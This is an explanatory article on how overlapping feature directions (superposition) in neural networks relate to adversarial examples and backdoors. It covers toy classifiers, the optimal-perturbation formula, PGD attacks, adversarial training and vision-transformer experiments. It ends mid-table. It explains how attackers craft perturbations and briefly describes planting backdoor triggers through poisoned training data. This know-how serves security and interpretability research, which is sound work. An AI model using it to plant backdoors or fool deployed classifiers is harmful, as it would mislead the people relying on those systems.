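# Shared feature directions as a source of adversarial and backdoor vulnerability in neural networks

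## What does it mean for concepts to share directions in a neural network?

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. These have to represent many properties of the input, such as whether an image contains a wheel or whether a passage is in French. Researchers have found that many of these properties correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that a network often represents more properties than a layer has numbers. Some of the directions must then overlap, so an input with one property can register faintly as having another.

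The overlap may make networks more vulnerable to two kinds of attack. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make an accurate classifier fail, and someone with access to a model's training can plant behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret signal. Researchers disagree about how much either attack depends on overlapping directions, and stating the disagreement precisely takes a little linear algebra.

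### Features as directions

Take a layer with d neurons, each of which contributes one number. The activations on a single input form a vector h with d entries, which is a point in d-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and its feature direction is the vector along which the network represents it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave this picture the form that most later work uses. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, then with M features in all the activation vector is roughly a sum:

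h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

The features themselves may be complicated functions of pixels or words. Only the last step, from feature strengths to activations, is linear. Elhage and colleagues point out that this format suits networks because layers mostly take weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a linear feature in one step. Many properties fit this description well enough that changing the activations along a direction changes the output accordingly. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an exception, in which representations of days and months form circles in a plane. The field also has no settled definition of a feature.

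To find how strongly feature j is present, a later layer can take the dot product of h with vⱼ, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. If every direction has length one, the result is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The term aⱼ is the correct reading for feature j. The sum after it is interference, the error that other active features add to that reading. Each of these features i contributes its strength times vⱼ · vᵢ, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the directions are orthogonal, the cosine is zero and feature i adds no interference. If the cosine is 0.1, a feature with strength 3 adds 0.3 to the reading for feature j, whether or not feature j is in the input.

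A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions. In superposition, a network represents more features than there are dimensions, so some feature directions cannot be orthogonal. Superposition seems to be normal in large models. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The image classifier ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B predicts tokens from a vocabulary of more than 128,000 using 4,096 dimensions.

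The overlap that this forces can be small, because the number of almost orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. By the Welch bound, some pair among M unit vectors in d dimensions must have a cosine of at least √((M−d)/(d(M−1))) in absolute value. This minimum is about 0.03 for ResNet-18 and about 0.015 for Llama, but the largest overlap in a trained network may be larger.

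### Why interference stays small on ordinary inputs

A single overlap of 0.03 does no harm, but interference is the sum of the contributions from all active features. On natural inputs this sum has few nonzero terms because features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. A photograph of a street contains wheels and windows but no penguins, violins or handwriting, so most of the aᵢ are zero. Shi and colleagues show that if no two directions overlap by more than μ, and at most k features are active with strengths no greater than one, the interference cannot exceed kμ. Ten active features with overlaps of 0.03 produce interference of at most 0.3, and usually less, since positive and negative contributions partly cancel.

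Networks can also filter out false readings. Many apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training can add a negative bias, a constant that pushes small false readings below zero so that the ReLU removes them. Shi and colleagues work through a case with three features in a plane at 120° to each other, so that every pair has a dot product of −1/2. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so two numbers are enough to represent three features without error. If two features are active together, each has a reading of 1/2 instead of 1. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and h is zero, as it would be for an empty input, so no later computation can distinguish the two cases.

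Sharing directions therefore works only while combinations of features whose overlaps add up are rare, and someone who chooses the input can choose such a combination. A hundred features at a strength of 0.2, each overlapping the target by 0.03 with the same sign, add 0.6 to its reading, twice the limit in the earlier example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) compare this with compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Its guarantees cover random conditions, not adversarial ones. Elhage and colleagues had already found that their toy models became more vulnerable as superposition appeared.

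### Polysemantic neurons without interference

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, are common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) mentions vision neurons that respond to both poetry and dice. It also cites a study of GPT-2, an early language model, in which short machine-written explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons. Chan argues that polysemanticity is something researchers observe, while superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. People in the field often treat the two as the same thing, which is a serious mistake in the study of attacks.

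Neurons can be polysemantic even when the features they represent have orthogonal directions. Suppose two neurons represent one feature with the direction (1, 1)/√2 and another with the direction (1, −1)/√2. When only the first feature is active, the neurons read 0.71 and 0.71; when only the second is, they read 0.71 and −0.71. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the feature directions are just the neuron axes rotated by 45°, which keeps them orthogonal, and their dot product is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. A readout along either direction therefore recovers its own feature exactly, and changing the second feature doesn't affect the first. An attacker can exploit directions that aren't orthogonal, but listing the features each neuron responds to doesn't show whether they are.

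The same two directions appear in a small network that Chan describes, which uses four neurons to multiply x by y. It approximates (x+y)²/4 − (x−y)²/4, which equals xy. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find neurons that respond to both and might well conclude that the network uses superposition, even though the problem has two features and two dimensions.

Chance can also put two features on one neuron. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* and show that it arises even when there are enough neurons for every feature. The random weights at the start of training may make one neuron the best match for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens this overlap. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, about eight pairs of features would be expected to start on the same neuron. Sparse features seldom appear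 together, so training does little to separate them. Features that end up on the same neuron's axis have overlapping directions, so extra neurons don't guarantee orthogonal ones.

Researchers who want to keep concepts separate look for monosemantic features, units that each respond to only one concept, or for a disentangled representation, in which different factors of the input occupy different units or directions.

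### Finding the directions in a trained network

Researchers can read feature directions directly from the weights in a toy model or in the last layer of a classifier, but have to estimate them elsewhere.

A linear probe does this for a property chosen in advance. The researcher collects activations from inputs with known labels, such as French and not French, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, since even networks with random weights make many properties linearly readable. A probe can also fail when the information is present. Shi and colleagues work out a case in which two sparse features share one dimension with opposite signs. A ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while no linear readout explains more than half the variance of either.

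A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of properties. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in two steps:

z = σ(Uh + b), then ĥ = Dz + c

The first step turns the activation vector h into a much longer list of coefficients z, using a function σ such as the ReLU. The second rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the columns of D, which are the dictionary directions. U, D, b and c are learned. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ and penalises or caps the number of active coefficients, so that each activation is rebuilt from only a few directions. The hope is that the dictionary directions are the network's own feature directions. Older methods such as principal component analysis cannot return more directions than the layer has dimensions, so they cannot recover all the features under superposition.

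A sparse autoencoder (SAE) always returns a dictionary of directions, and the researcher chooses its size. The dictionary may split one feature into several. More worryingly, Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Three reasons for overlap

According to the theory of superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some unrelated features must have directions that partly overlap.

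Associations in the data can also align directions, and this overlap may be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Words that occur together received aligned directions. The presence of "December" increases the reading for "Christmas", and since the two words tend to appear in the same passage, this interference improves the reconstruction on average. Clusters of related words were distinct when the layer had 200 dimensions, weaker at 800, and distinct again when training penalised large weights. The two causes are therefore hard to separate even here, because the data determine which words' directions align and the pressure to compress affects how closely they do.

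Two apparent features can also share a direction because the model represents them as a single, more abstract concept. A model that handles both text and images, for example, may have one unit for spiders that responds to both the printed word and a photograph. Counted as two features, the word and the picture share a direction, but the model has represented one concept. The explainer *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a test for such cases, using a neuron that responds to cats and to cars. If the neuron represented a shared property such as sleekness, images generated to activate it should include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. Researchers who tried this got only cats and cars. The test depends on guessing the right property, which can be hard. A commenter on Chan's post imagines a direction that tracks entropy, which rises both when a system warms and when two gases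 mix. An observer who knew little thermodynamics would call that direction polysemantic because the two events would seem unrelated.

The readout formula contains only the dot product, so an overlap of a given size adds the same amount to the readout whatever its cause. But the cause matters when judging whether the overlap is a fault. A network is working correctly when a photograph of a spider activates its "spider" concept. If "December" raises the activation of "Christmas", that is a reasonable inference, though someone could exploit it. Two unrelated features that overlap because the layer has too few dimensions are a defect, which a wider layer might fix.

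Measurements on trained models often cannot separate these cases. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) examines neurons that respond to "bank" in both the financial and the riverside sense, which standard metrics count as superposition. In all nine language models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning produced more overlap than pairs that shared a meaning but not the word. Between 18 and 36 percent of the SAE features active on such words did not distinguish the senses, and for GPT-2 a dictionary four times as large hardly changed the proportion.

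A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can itself introduce overlap, because it tends to mix features that frequently occur together, according to the theory in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026). Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet measured how much each explanation contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model. Much of the evidence from real networks can therefore show that directions overlap, but not why.

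### What the attacker controls

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model errs, although its true label is unchanged. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x and keeps its size within a fixed budget ε. For images the budget often means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one update:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)) )

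The loss L measures how badly the model does on the true label y. Its gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that increases the loss. The attack moves each pixel by a small step α in that direction, and Π then brings any pixel that has moved outside the budget back inside it. Stevinson and colleagues, for instance, take 50 steps of size ε/4 and restart the search five times.

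Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated strength. An attack transfers when it is made on one model and also succeeds on another. A rival to the superposition account attributes adversarial vulnerability to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

The attacker here controls only the input at run time. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this kind of attack evasion, and distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the model fully and can compute its gradients, from black-box attackers, who may only be able to send queries. Transfer matters most to black-box attackers, because they can prepare an attack on their own model.

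A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger may be a pattern in the corner of an image, a word or a context. Typically the attacker adds it to some of the training examples and gives those examples a label of their choice. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label but behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. An attacker with more access can alter the weights or the training code directly. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only kind in the literature that need control of both training data and test data, because someone has to plant the trigger and later present it. A backdoor attacker can change the model's feature directions, instead of having to exploit whatever overlaps training left between them, as an evasion attacker does.

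## How can a change to one concept's input flip the answer on another?

Stevinson and colleagues built a classifier small enough that a reader can work through by hand how an attacker exploits overlapping directions. Several groups have used similar toy models to test whether superposition causes the vulnerability.

### A classifier with too few dimensions

The input to the classifier is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which represent evidence for k classes (k now counts classes, not active features). Each class has its own entries in the list, and the correct answer is the class whose entries have the largest sum. Most entries are zero on any one input. The network has two steps:

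h = W_e x, then z = W_d h

The encoder W_e compresses the input into a vector h of m numbers. The decoder W_d turns h into k scores, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Column i of W_e is the feature direction vᵢ, and row i of W_d is the readout wᵢ, so the score of class i is zᵢ = wᵢ · h. During training, all the input entries for one class end up with nearly the same direction, and the readout for that class ends up close to it. Even when m is smaller than k, so that some directions overlap, the trained networks answer correctly more than 95 percent of the time.

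In this task, researchers can check whether an attack changed the true label by adding up the evidence again afterward. With photographs, they usually have to assume that a small perturbation leaves the true label unchanged.

Take three classes with one entry each and a two-dimensional layer. Let the directions be v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (−1, 1)/√2, and let each readout equal its direction. The third direction has a cosine of −0.71 with the first and 0.71 with the second.

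The input (0.6, 0.5, 0) gives h = (0.6, 0.5) and scores of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.07, so the network correctly outputs class 1. The attacker then raises the third entry from 0 to 0.08. This adds 0.08 × v₃, or about (−0.057, 0.057), to h, which becomes roughly (0.543, 0.557). The scores are now 0.543, 0.557 and 0.009, so the network outputs class 2. The correct answer is still class 1, because the evidence is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.08. The attacker has reversed the order of the first two classes by changing only the evidence for class 3, whose score is still close to zero.

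Each unit of feature 3 lowers class 1's score by 0.71 and raises class 2's by the same amount. Class 1 led by only 0.1, so increasing the third entry by 0.071 is enough to remove its lead.

This cannot happen when the three directions are orthogonal and have length one, which requires three dimensions. The scores then equal the evidence, so raising the third entry changes only the third score. The answer changes when that entry exceeds 0.6, but class 3 is then the correct answer.

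### The best perturbation

The attacker can do better by changing all three entries at once. Suppose the correct class is s and the attacker wants the network to prefer a target class t. The attacker may add any perturbation δ whose length ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most ε. The perturbation moves h by W_e δ, so the new margin between the two scores is

z_t − z_s = (w_t − w_s) · h + (w_t − w_s) · W_e δ

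The first term doesn't depend on δ. The second equals δ · g, where

g = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so

δ · g ≤ ‖δ‖ ‖g‖ ≤ ε‖g‖

When g is not zero, the attacker reaches this limit by pointing δ in the direction of g and using the whole budget. The best perturbation is therefore δ* = εg/‖g‖, which raises the margin by ε‖g‖ (Stevinson and colleagues, Proposition 1).

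Entry i of g is vᵢ · (w_t − w_s), which is feature i's overlap with the target readout minus its overlap with the source readout. The attacker should raise features that overlap more with the target readout, lower features that overlap more with the source readout, and change each in proportion to the difference. Changing a feature that overlaps equally with both doesn't help.

For an attack from class 1 to class 2 in the worked example, w₂ − w₁ = (−1, 1), which gives g = (−1, 1, √2), with length 2. The largest change is to feature 3, which belongs to neither class. A perturbation only slightly longer than 0.05 flips the answer. The evidence is then about 0.575, 0.525 and 0.035, so class 1 is still correct by a margin of about 0.05. Raising feature 3 alone would take a perturbation of 0.071 to flip the answer.

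In an orthogonal network, the same formula gives g = (−1, 1, 0). The attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.071, which brings the first two entries to 0.55 each, so the true answer changes at the same point as the network's.

The formula thus describes the best perturbation with or without superposition. As Shi and colleagues warn, it does not by itself establish superposition as the source of vulnerability. Superposition adds the nonzero entries for other classes, which allow the network's answer to change before the true answer does.

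The formula also covers only two classes at a time. With more classes, a third may score higher than the target as the input changes, so a targeted attack has to account for more than one boundary. In an example with seven classes and two dimensions, PGD moved an input from class 2 to class 6. The signs and sizes of the changes to the input follow from the angle between each class direction and the shift in h, even though the changes look arbitrary.

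### Equal rank, different attacks

Earlier researchers had linked adversarial vulnerability to weight matrices of low rank, whose outputs occupy few dimensions. A bottleneck of m dimensions limits the rank to m, so rank alone could explain the vulnerability. To show that feature directions also matter, Stevinson and colleagues compare two three-class models that have the same rank and use the same plane.

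In both models, v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). Model A has v₃ = (1, 1)/√2, and Model B has v₃ = (1, −1)/√2. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the entry of g for feature 3 is zero in Model A and −√2 in Model B, so an attacker would leave feature 3 unchanged in Model A and lower it sharply in Model B.

In Model A, feature 3 overlaps equally with the other two features, so raising it adds the same amount to both of their scores and leaves the margin between them unchanged. Model A is still vulnerable, however. An input of (0.6, 0, 0.5) gives class 1 a score of 0.954 and class 3 a score of 0.924. Raising feature 2 by 0.05 leaves the class 1 score unchanged but increases the class 3 score to 0.960, so the model wrongly answers class 3.

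The attack therefore depends on all the dot products between directions, which the rank doesn't determine. Rotating all the directions and readouts together preserves these dot products, so the best attack stays the same. This is why attacks can transfer between toy models that have learned the same arrangement.

### Changing the amount of superposition

The algebra shows what an attacker could do with overlapping directions. But training might suppress the effect, for instance through a ReLU with a negative bias, so the next step is to vary superposition in trained networks and measure how the effect changes.

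Elhage and colleagues did this first, in 2022, with a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it:

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The model reconstructs its input instead of classifying it, so the attacker tries to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. The experimenter controls superposition by varying sparsity, measured here as the probability that a feature is zero. The network represents more features when they are sparser.

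The model multiplies its input by the matrix WᵀW, then adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Without superposition, the row of WᵀW for a represented feature is 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. With superposition, the zeros become small positive and negative numbers, each of which lets another feature change the output. Elhage and colleagues first tried gradient attacks, but on very sparse inputs the ReLUs were at zero 99 percent of the time and gave almost no gradient. They instead calculated the best attack on each output from its row of WᵀW and kept the most damaging one.

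The perturbations could be up to a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues note that more data may not help, since a network that optimally fits unlimited sparse data still uses superposition. But they hesitate to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

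Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment in 2025. They trained 30 models, each with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, on data in which the share of active features ranged from 100 percent to 10 percent. Their main attack adds a little noise to get around the gradient problem, then takes one step along the gradient of the total reconstruction error. They compared each model with the one trained on the densest data, because that model has no superposition. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, and the correlation was about 0.99 when they used the calculated attack of Elhage and colleagues.

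The geometry of the feature directions helps explain such a high correlation. If the directions have length one, a perturbation of length ε can change the reading on feature i by at most ε times the length of row i of WᵀW. Elhage and colleagues define a feature's dimensionality Dᵢ as the fraction of a dimension dedicated to it. For directions of length one, Dᵢ is 1 divided by the squared length of the same row, so the largest change in the reading is ε/√Dᵢ and the largest squared error is ε²/Dᵢ. If all features have equal shares, 1/Dᵢ is the number of features per dimension. The worst error on a single feature before the ReLU must therefore grow with superposition. The experiments show that the ReLU and the learned bias don't prevent this growth.

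Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs on which the models are tested, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the effect they report, because fewer active features leave fewer ReLUs open and less of the attack gets through. That is plausible, but changing superposition while keeping the data fixed would be a better test.

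Vulnerability dropped noticeably at moderate sparsity, contrary to the upward trend, even though the models had more features per dimension than those without superposition. At this sparsity, models tend to arrange features in antipodal pairs, which point in exactly opposite directions and share one dimension. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the drop, but they suspect that some arrangements are safer than others with the same amount of superposition. One possible reason is that each feature in an antipodal pair interferes with only one other. When one is active, the reading on its partner is well below zero, so the ReLU still outputs zero if that reading changes slightly.

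The printed formula for features per dimension in Gorton and Lewis's paper appears to contain a mistake. Elhage and colleagues add the squares of all the weights in W and divide by the number of hidden dimensions. The sum roughly counts the represented features, because each represented feature's direction has a length near one and each omitted feature's direction has a length near zero. Gorton and Lewis print the same sum divided by n, which they define as the number of input features, 100. Even a model that represented every feature would then score only about 1, yet they treat any value above 1 as proof of superposition. Dividing by the 20 hidden dimensions instead gives a maximum of about 5, which is consistent with that threshold.

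This is almost certainly a slip in notation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) uses the same toy model and divides by its 20 hidden dimensions, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) also divides by the width of the bottleneck. Changing the denominator multiplies every value by the same constant, so it doesn't affect the correlation with vulnerability.

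### Do attacks follow the overlaps?

Stevinson and colleagues tested their account more directly by comparing the perturbations that PGD finds with those that Proposition 1 predicts. They trained five classifiers in each of three sizes and attacked them with a budget of ε = 0.2. The average cosine between the actual and predicted perturbations was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. It was zero for random directions. Adding a ReLU and biases to the decoder hardly changed the results for the two larger sizes.

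They also tried two attacks that do not use the network's gradients. One estimates the gradient from small differences in the output, and its cosine with the prediction was 0.86 for 30 classes and 0.79 for 90. The other, Square Attack, searches at random using only the scores, and its cosine with the prediction was 0.55 for 90 classes.

These figures confirm the algebra, but they are weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability. In a linear network the gradient of the margin between two classes is g everywhere, so an attack that follows the gradient moves roughly along g with or without superposition. In the original experiment, PGD stopped as soon as the answer changed. An independent replication in 2026 let it continue to the best perturbation it could find, and the cosine rose to 1.00 in all three sizes. Targeted attacks between every pair of classes also matched the formula,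 even when there were as many dimensions as classes and so no superposition to exploit, although in that case they failed to fool the network.

The replication also added a harder baseline, random perturbations that succeeded by luck. It is harder because any successful perturbation must point at least partly towards the boundary. The average cosine for these random perturbations was 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 in the three sizes, well above zero but far below PGD's.

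### More classes than dimensions

A better test is whether attacks succeed more often as the directions become more crowded. Stevinson and colleagues kept the width m fixed and increased the number of classes. The table gives the robust accuracy they reported at ε = 0.2, along with the replication's results.

| Classes per dimension (k/m) | Original, m = 2 | Replication, m = 2 | Original, m = 5 | Replication, m = 5 |
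|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Robust accuracy falls in every column as the number of classes grows. In two dimensions, it drops from 98.7 percent with two classes to 11.1 percent with eight.

Simple geometry predicts a fall of this kind. Suppose four or more class directions are evenly spaced around a circle, and only one class is active, with strength a. If the attacker can move each entry up or down, the shortest perturbation that changes the answer to a neighbouring class has length

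a · sin(π/k) / √(k/2)

This is 0.50a for four classes, 0.29a for six and 0.19a for eight. As more classes share the circle, neighbouring readouts become more alike, so the active class has a smaller lead, and the attacker has more other features through which to reduce it. With eight classes, a budget of 0.2 is enough for almost any input of this kind, and the attack removes less than 4 percent of the correct class's evidence.

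However, increasing k at a fixed width both crowds the directions and gives the network more classes to confuse. The two widths in the table help separate these effects. A network with ten classes in five dimensions had a robust accuracy of 87.2 percent, while one with eight classes in two dimensions had 11.1 percent. In the replication, the figures were 70.5 and 18.7 percent. The network with more classes was much more robust in both cases, so the number of classes alone can't explain the fall.

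The replication reproduced the trend, but some of its numbers are quite different from the original's. Its networks with m = 2 were more robust, which the replication attributes to training for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. Its networks with m = 5 and more classes than dimensions were less robust, because it used a stronger attack with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. The original paper describes this attack, but its released code does not include it. Even when run as released, that code gives 97.0 percent for ten classes in five dimensions, while the paper reports 87.2 percent.

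Stevinson and colleagues make a secondary claim that a wider layer is more robust at the same ratio of classes to dimensions. Their figures support this for ratios of 2, 3 and 4, but not for a ratio of 1. In the replication, the wider layer was clearly more robust only at a ratio of 4, and it was less robust at a ratio of 2. A separate effect of width therefore doesn't look as well supported as the effect of crowding, which looks solid.

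### Removing the overlap

If interference causes the vulnerability, attacks should fail when the directions are orthogonal. Networks with as many dimensions as classes learned orthogonal directions, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful adversarial example against them in 1,000 attempts at any perturbation limit they tried.

The task nearly guarantees this result. If the directions and readouts are orthogonal and equally long, the scores are proportional to the evidence, so the network computes the correct answer for every possible input and has no adversarial examples. The control does show that superposition is what separates the vulnerable networks from the perfect ones in this task, but real tasks have no such simple rule for a network to match exactly. Shi and colleagues raise another limitation, that the control changes the width relative to the number of classes. It doesn't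 show what would happen if a layer of fixed width could represent more features than dimensions without overlap, which no layer can do.

In another control, Stevinson and colleagues kept superposition in the network but exempted one class by forcing its direction to stay orthogonal to all the others during training. When they attacked pairs of the remaining classes, the perturbations did not change the orthogonal class's inputs. Proposition 1 predicts this, because the entries of g for that class are zero. The orthogonal class and the others are in the same network, so differences in width or training can't explain the result.

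Together, these experiments support Stevinson and colleagues' claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability. The researchers don't claim that it is necessary. An attacker uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and in a network with enough dimensions to represent its features separately, that may be something other than superposition.

At k = m no attack succeeded, yet robust accuracy was 98.7 percent for m = 2 and 92.0 percent for m = 5. An attack counts as a success only if it changes the network's answer while the true class, recalculated from the altered input, stays the same. The definition of robust accuracy doesn't mention whether the true class stays the same, so the shortfall from 100 percent might come from cases in which the attack changed the true class.

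A rough calculation suggests that the robust accuracy measure also uses the class recalculated after the perturbation. Sparse inputs often have only one active entry, with a strength between 0 and 1. In an orthogonal network, a perturbation of length 0.2 can close a gap of up to 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28, so it could change the true class of about 28 percent of these inputs. If those cases counted as errors, robust accuracy would be closer to 72 percent than to 98.7.

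The missing cases are more likely to be mistakes that the network makes before any attack. These lower robust accuracy but don't count as successful attacks, because the attacker did not cause them. They could easily account for the 1.3 percent shortfall at m = 2. At m = 5 the shortfall is 8 percent, and Stevinson and colleagues report ordinary error rates below 5 percent, so these mistakes can't explain all of it. The "zero" may come from a different or better-trained network. The replication used longer training and reached 97.3 percent robust accuracy at m = 5 despite its stronger attack, which suggests that incomplete training caused part of the shortfall.

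### Training against attacks

So far the experimenters have changed superposition and measured vulnerability. They can also train a network to resist attacks and measure the effect on superposition. The usual method is adversarial training, which means generating attacks during training and teaching the network to give the right output on them.

Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training in 2022, attacking one random feature at a time. Superposition decreased, but it disappeared only when the perturbations were 80 percent as long as the inputs, which is far too large for a realistic attack.

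In a fuller test, Gorton and Lewis trained their toy models for 150,000 steps with equal weight on clean and attacked inputs, using perturbations a tenth as long as the input. At a given sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than ordinary ones. Comparing them reduces the earlier problem of changing data, because each pair of models saw the same distribution of features. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model. An attacked input activated many interfering features in that model but few in the one trained on attacked inputs.

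The robust models were often less vulnerable than ordinary models with the same number of features per dimension, so the amount of superposition did not fully explain vulnerability. Adversarial training seems to change both how many features there are and which directions overlap, although the overall geometry remained very similar.

Gorton and Lewis suggest thinking of ordinary training as reducing the average interference, and adversarial training as reducing the worst interference an attacker could arrange. But they don't show how adversarial training reduces the number of features. Elimadi finds that the network stops representing some of them. He repeated the experiment at four sparsity levels between 78 and 90 percent, a range he chose because adversarial training consistently dropped more features there than ordinary training did. Below about 70 percent sparsity both kinds of model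 drop most features, and above 98 percent both keep them all, so the effect may not extend far beyond the range he chose.

To find out which features disappear, Elimadi made data with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The weak ones stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels. Ordinary training removed none at the two highest levels.

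The clean result depends heavily on the experiment's parameters. At 90 percent sparsity, an attack a tenth as long as the average input has a length of roughly 0.9, while a weak feature cannot exceed 0.2. An attacker can therefore overwhelm any weak feature directly, even if its direction overlaps with no other. Unsurprisingly, the network stops representing features it cannot reconstruct under attack. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by discarding fragile features, but not that overlap made them fragile.

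Elimadi offers some evidence about overlap. In the first experiment, with features of equal strength, the dropped features had higher total interference than those that remained. The remaining ones often had a total near −1, as features in antipodal pairs would, which fits the drop in vulnerability that Gorton and Lewis saw for that arrangement. But the paper's formula for interference uses WWᵀ, which compares hidden units. Comparing features requires WᵀW. If the mistake is only in the paper, the finding may stand, but if it is also in the code, the numbers don't measure interference between features.

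This leaves two explanations for why robust toy models have less superposition. The network may be removing overlaps that attackers exploit, or it may be dropping features too weak to survive an attack, which incidentally reduces overlap among the rest. Gorton and Lewis found that robust models are safer than their feature count would predict, which suggests that the overlaps themselves play some role. Outside toy models, adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. Bereska and colleagues found that their estimate of this number rose as robustness improved in some trained image classifiers.

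## Do attacks on real image classifiers exploit this interference?

In the toy classifier, each input entry was evidence for one class, so an attacker could change that evidence directly. With a photograph, an attacker can change only pixels, and many nonlinear layers separate the pixels from the directions that represent classes. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the geometry of a classifier's last layer still predicts what an attack does.

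### Two profiles of one attack

They mainly used vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. They trained 12-layer ViTs from scratch on three sets of small photographs: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). For STL-10, a fourth set, they used a convolutional network, ResNet-50, because 5,000 labelled images are too few to train a ViT of this size.

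Each classifier had a bottleneck of m dimensions just before the output. As in the toy classifier, the final layer, or head, scores class c as z_c = w_c · h, so its weight vectors are the class directions. For each dataset, m ranged from k/5 to k, where k is the number of classes.

For every successful attack, Stevinson and colleagues computed two lists with one number per class. The input-space profile a describes what the perturbation δ does to the scores:

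a_c = g_c · δ, where g_c = ∂z_c/∂x

The gradient g_c gives the effect of each pixel on the score of class c, so a_c estimates how much the perturbation raises that score. The latent profile r is a prediction from the head's weights alone. For an attack from source class s to target class t,

r_c = w_c · (w_t − w_s)

This is the overlap term from Proposition 1. If r_c is positive, an attack that moves h from the source readout towards the target readout should also raise the score of class c.

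They then took the Pearson correlation between the two lists, which is 1 when the lists rise and fall in proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. They included only the bystander classes, leaving out the source and target. A successful attack has to raise the target's score relative to the source's, and r is positive for the target and negative for the source by construction. Those two entries would therefore agree in almost any attack and inflate the correlation. As an example of bystander effects, one attack that made a ViT classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

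The table gives the average correlation when no pixel could change by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Network and dataset | m/k = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| ViT, Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
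| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-100 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

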